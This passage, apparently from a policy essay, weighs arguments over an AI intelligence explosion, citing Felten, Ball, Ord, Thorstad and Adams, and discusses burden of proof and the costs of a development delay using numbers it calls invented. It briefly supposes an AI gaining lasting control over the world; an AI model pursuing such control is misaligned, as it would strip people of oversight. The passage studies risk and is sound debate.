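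Felten raises two further difficulties in his CITP post. First, exponential growth isn't enough for an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Computing power grew roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, but its effects on society were gradual. Second, Felten says proponents must explain, consistently with their other claims, why an explosion hasn't happened already. They can reasonably answer that people did most of the work in earlier improvement loops, but then they can't also treat the long history of faster chips as evidence that an explosion is coming.

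Proponents then have to show how capability would lead to catastrophe. Ball objects to the assumption that an AI could do something just because it is superintelligent. A better argument would describe a route to lasting control, estimate the chance of success at each step, and allow for opponents who have AI of their own.

A proponent can also make a weaker claim. Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, but he considers one credible and worries about smaller accelerations too. If five years of progress happened in one, the minor accidents that normally lead people to regulate a technology might not happen first. The leading company could also get several years ahead of its rivals. These claims need evidence that AI can speed up research substantially for a while, which is much easier to find than evidence that r will stay above 1.

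### Who bears the burden of proof?

Felten puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion, which is fair when they are as certain as Good was. Thorstad also puts it on proponents, because he considers their claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability. But people who start with a higher prior won't agree that it is extraordinary. A more neutral rule is that anyone who makes a confident claim has to support it. "An explosion is likely" and "an AI takeover is highly unlikely" both need evidence, and failing to prove one doesn't establish the other.

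Governments and companies have to make policy decisions before anyone has proved either claim. Adams says worries about extreme AI risk aren't falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures, which he thinks would need a theory as rigorous as complexity theory. The complaint about falsifiability is useful, and people who hold these worries could answer it by stating in advance which measurements would change their minds. Ord suggests getting some data by requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

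Adams's demand for a formal theory is too strict. Drug regulators expect a manufacturer to show that a new drug is safe enough, rather than approving it because nobody has proved it dangerous, and they accept evidence from trials rather than requiring a formal proof. Ord applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers. He notes that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. Alon T. argues that we should take serious precautions unless we are reasonably confident that a catastrophe won't happen.

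This is a strong reason to put the burden of showing safety on developers, but a weaker one for any particular restriction, because restrictions have drawbacks and may not work. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence but accepts that it could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it ended. Thorstad adds that if the danger is distant, safety methods designed for today's systems may not suit later ones, and future generations may be better placed to act.

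Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a year's delay would postpone medical advances that could have saved three million lives. If the delay reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about eight million expected lives among people alive today and would be justified. If it reduced the chance by only 0.01 points, it would save about 800,000 and would not be justified unless future generations also counted. Someone who proposes the delay therefore needs evidence that it would reduce the risk enough, but doesn't have to prove that an explosion is likely.
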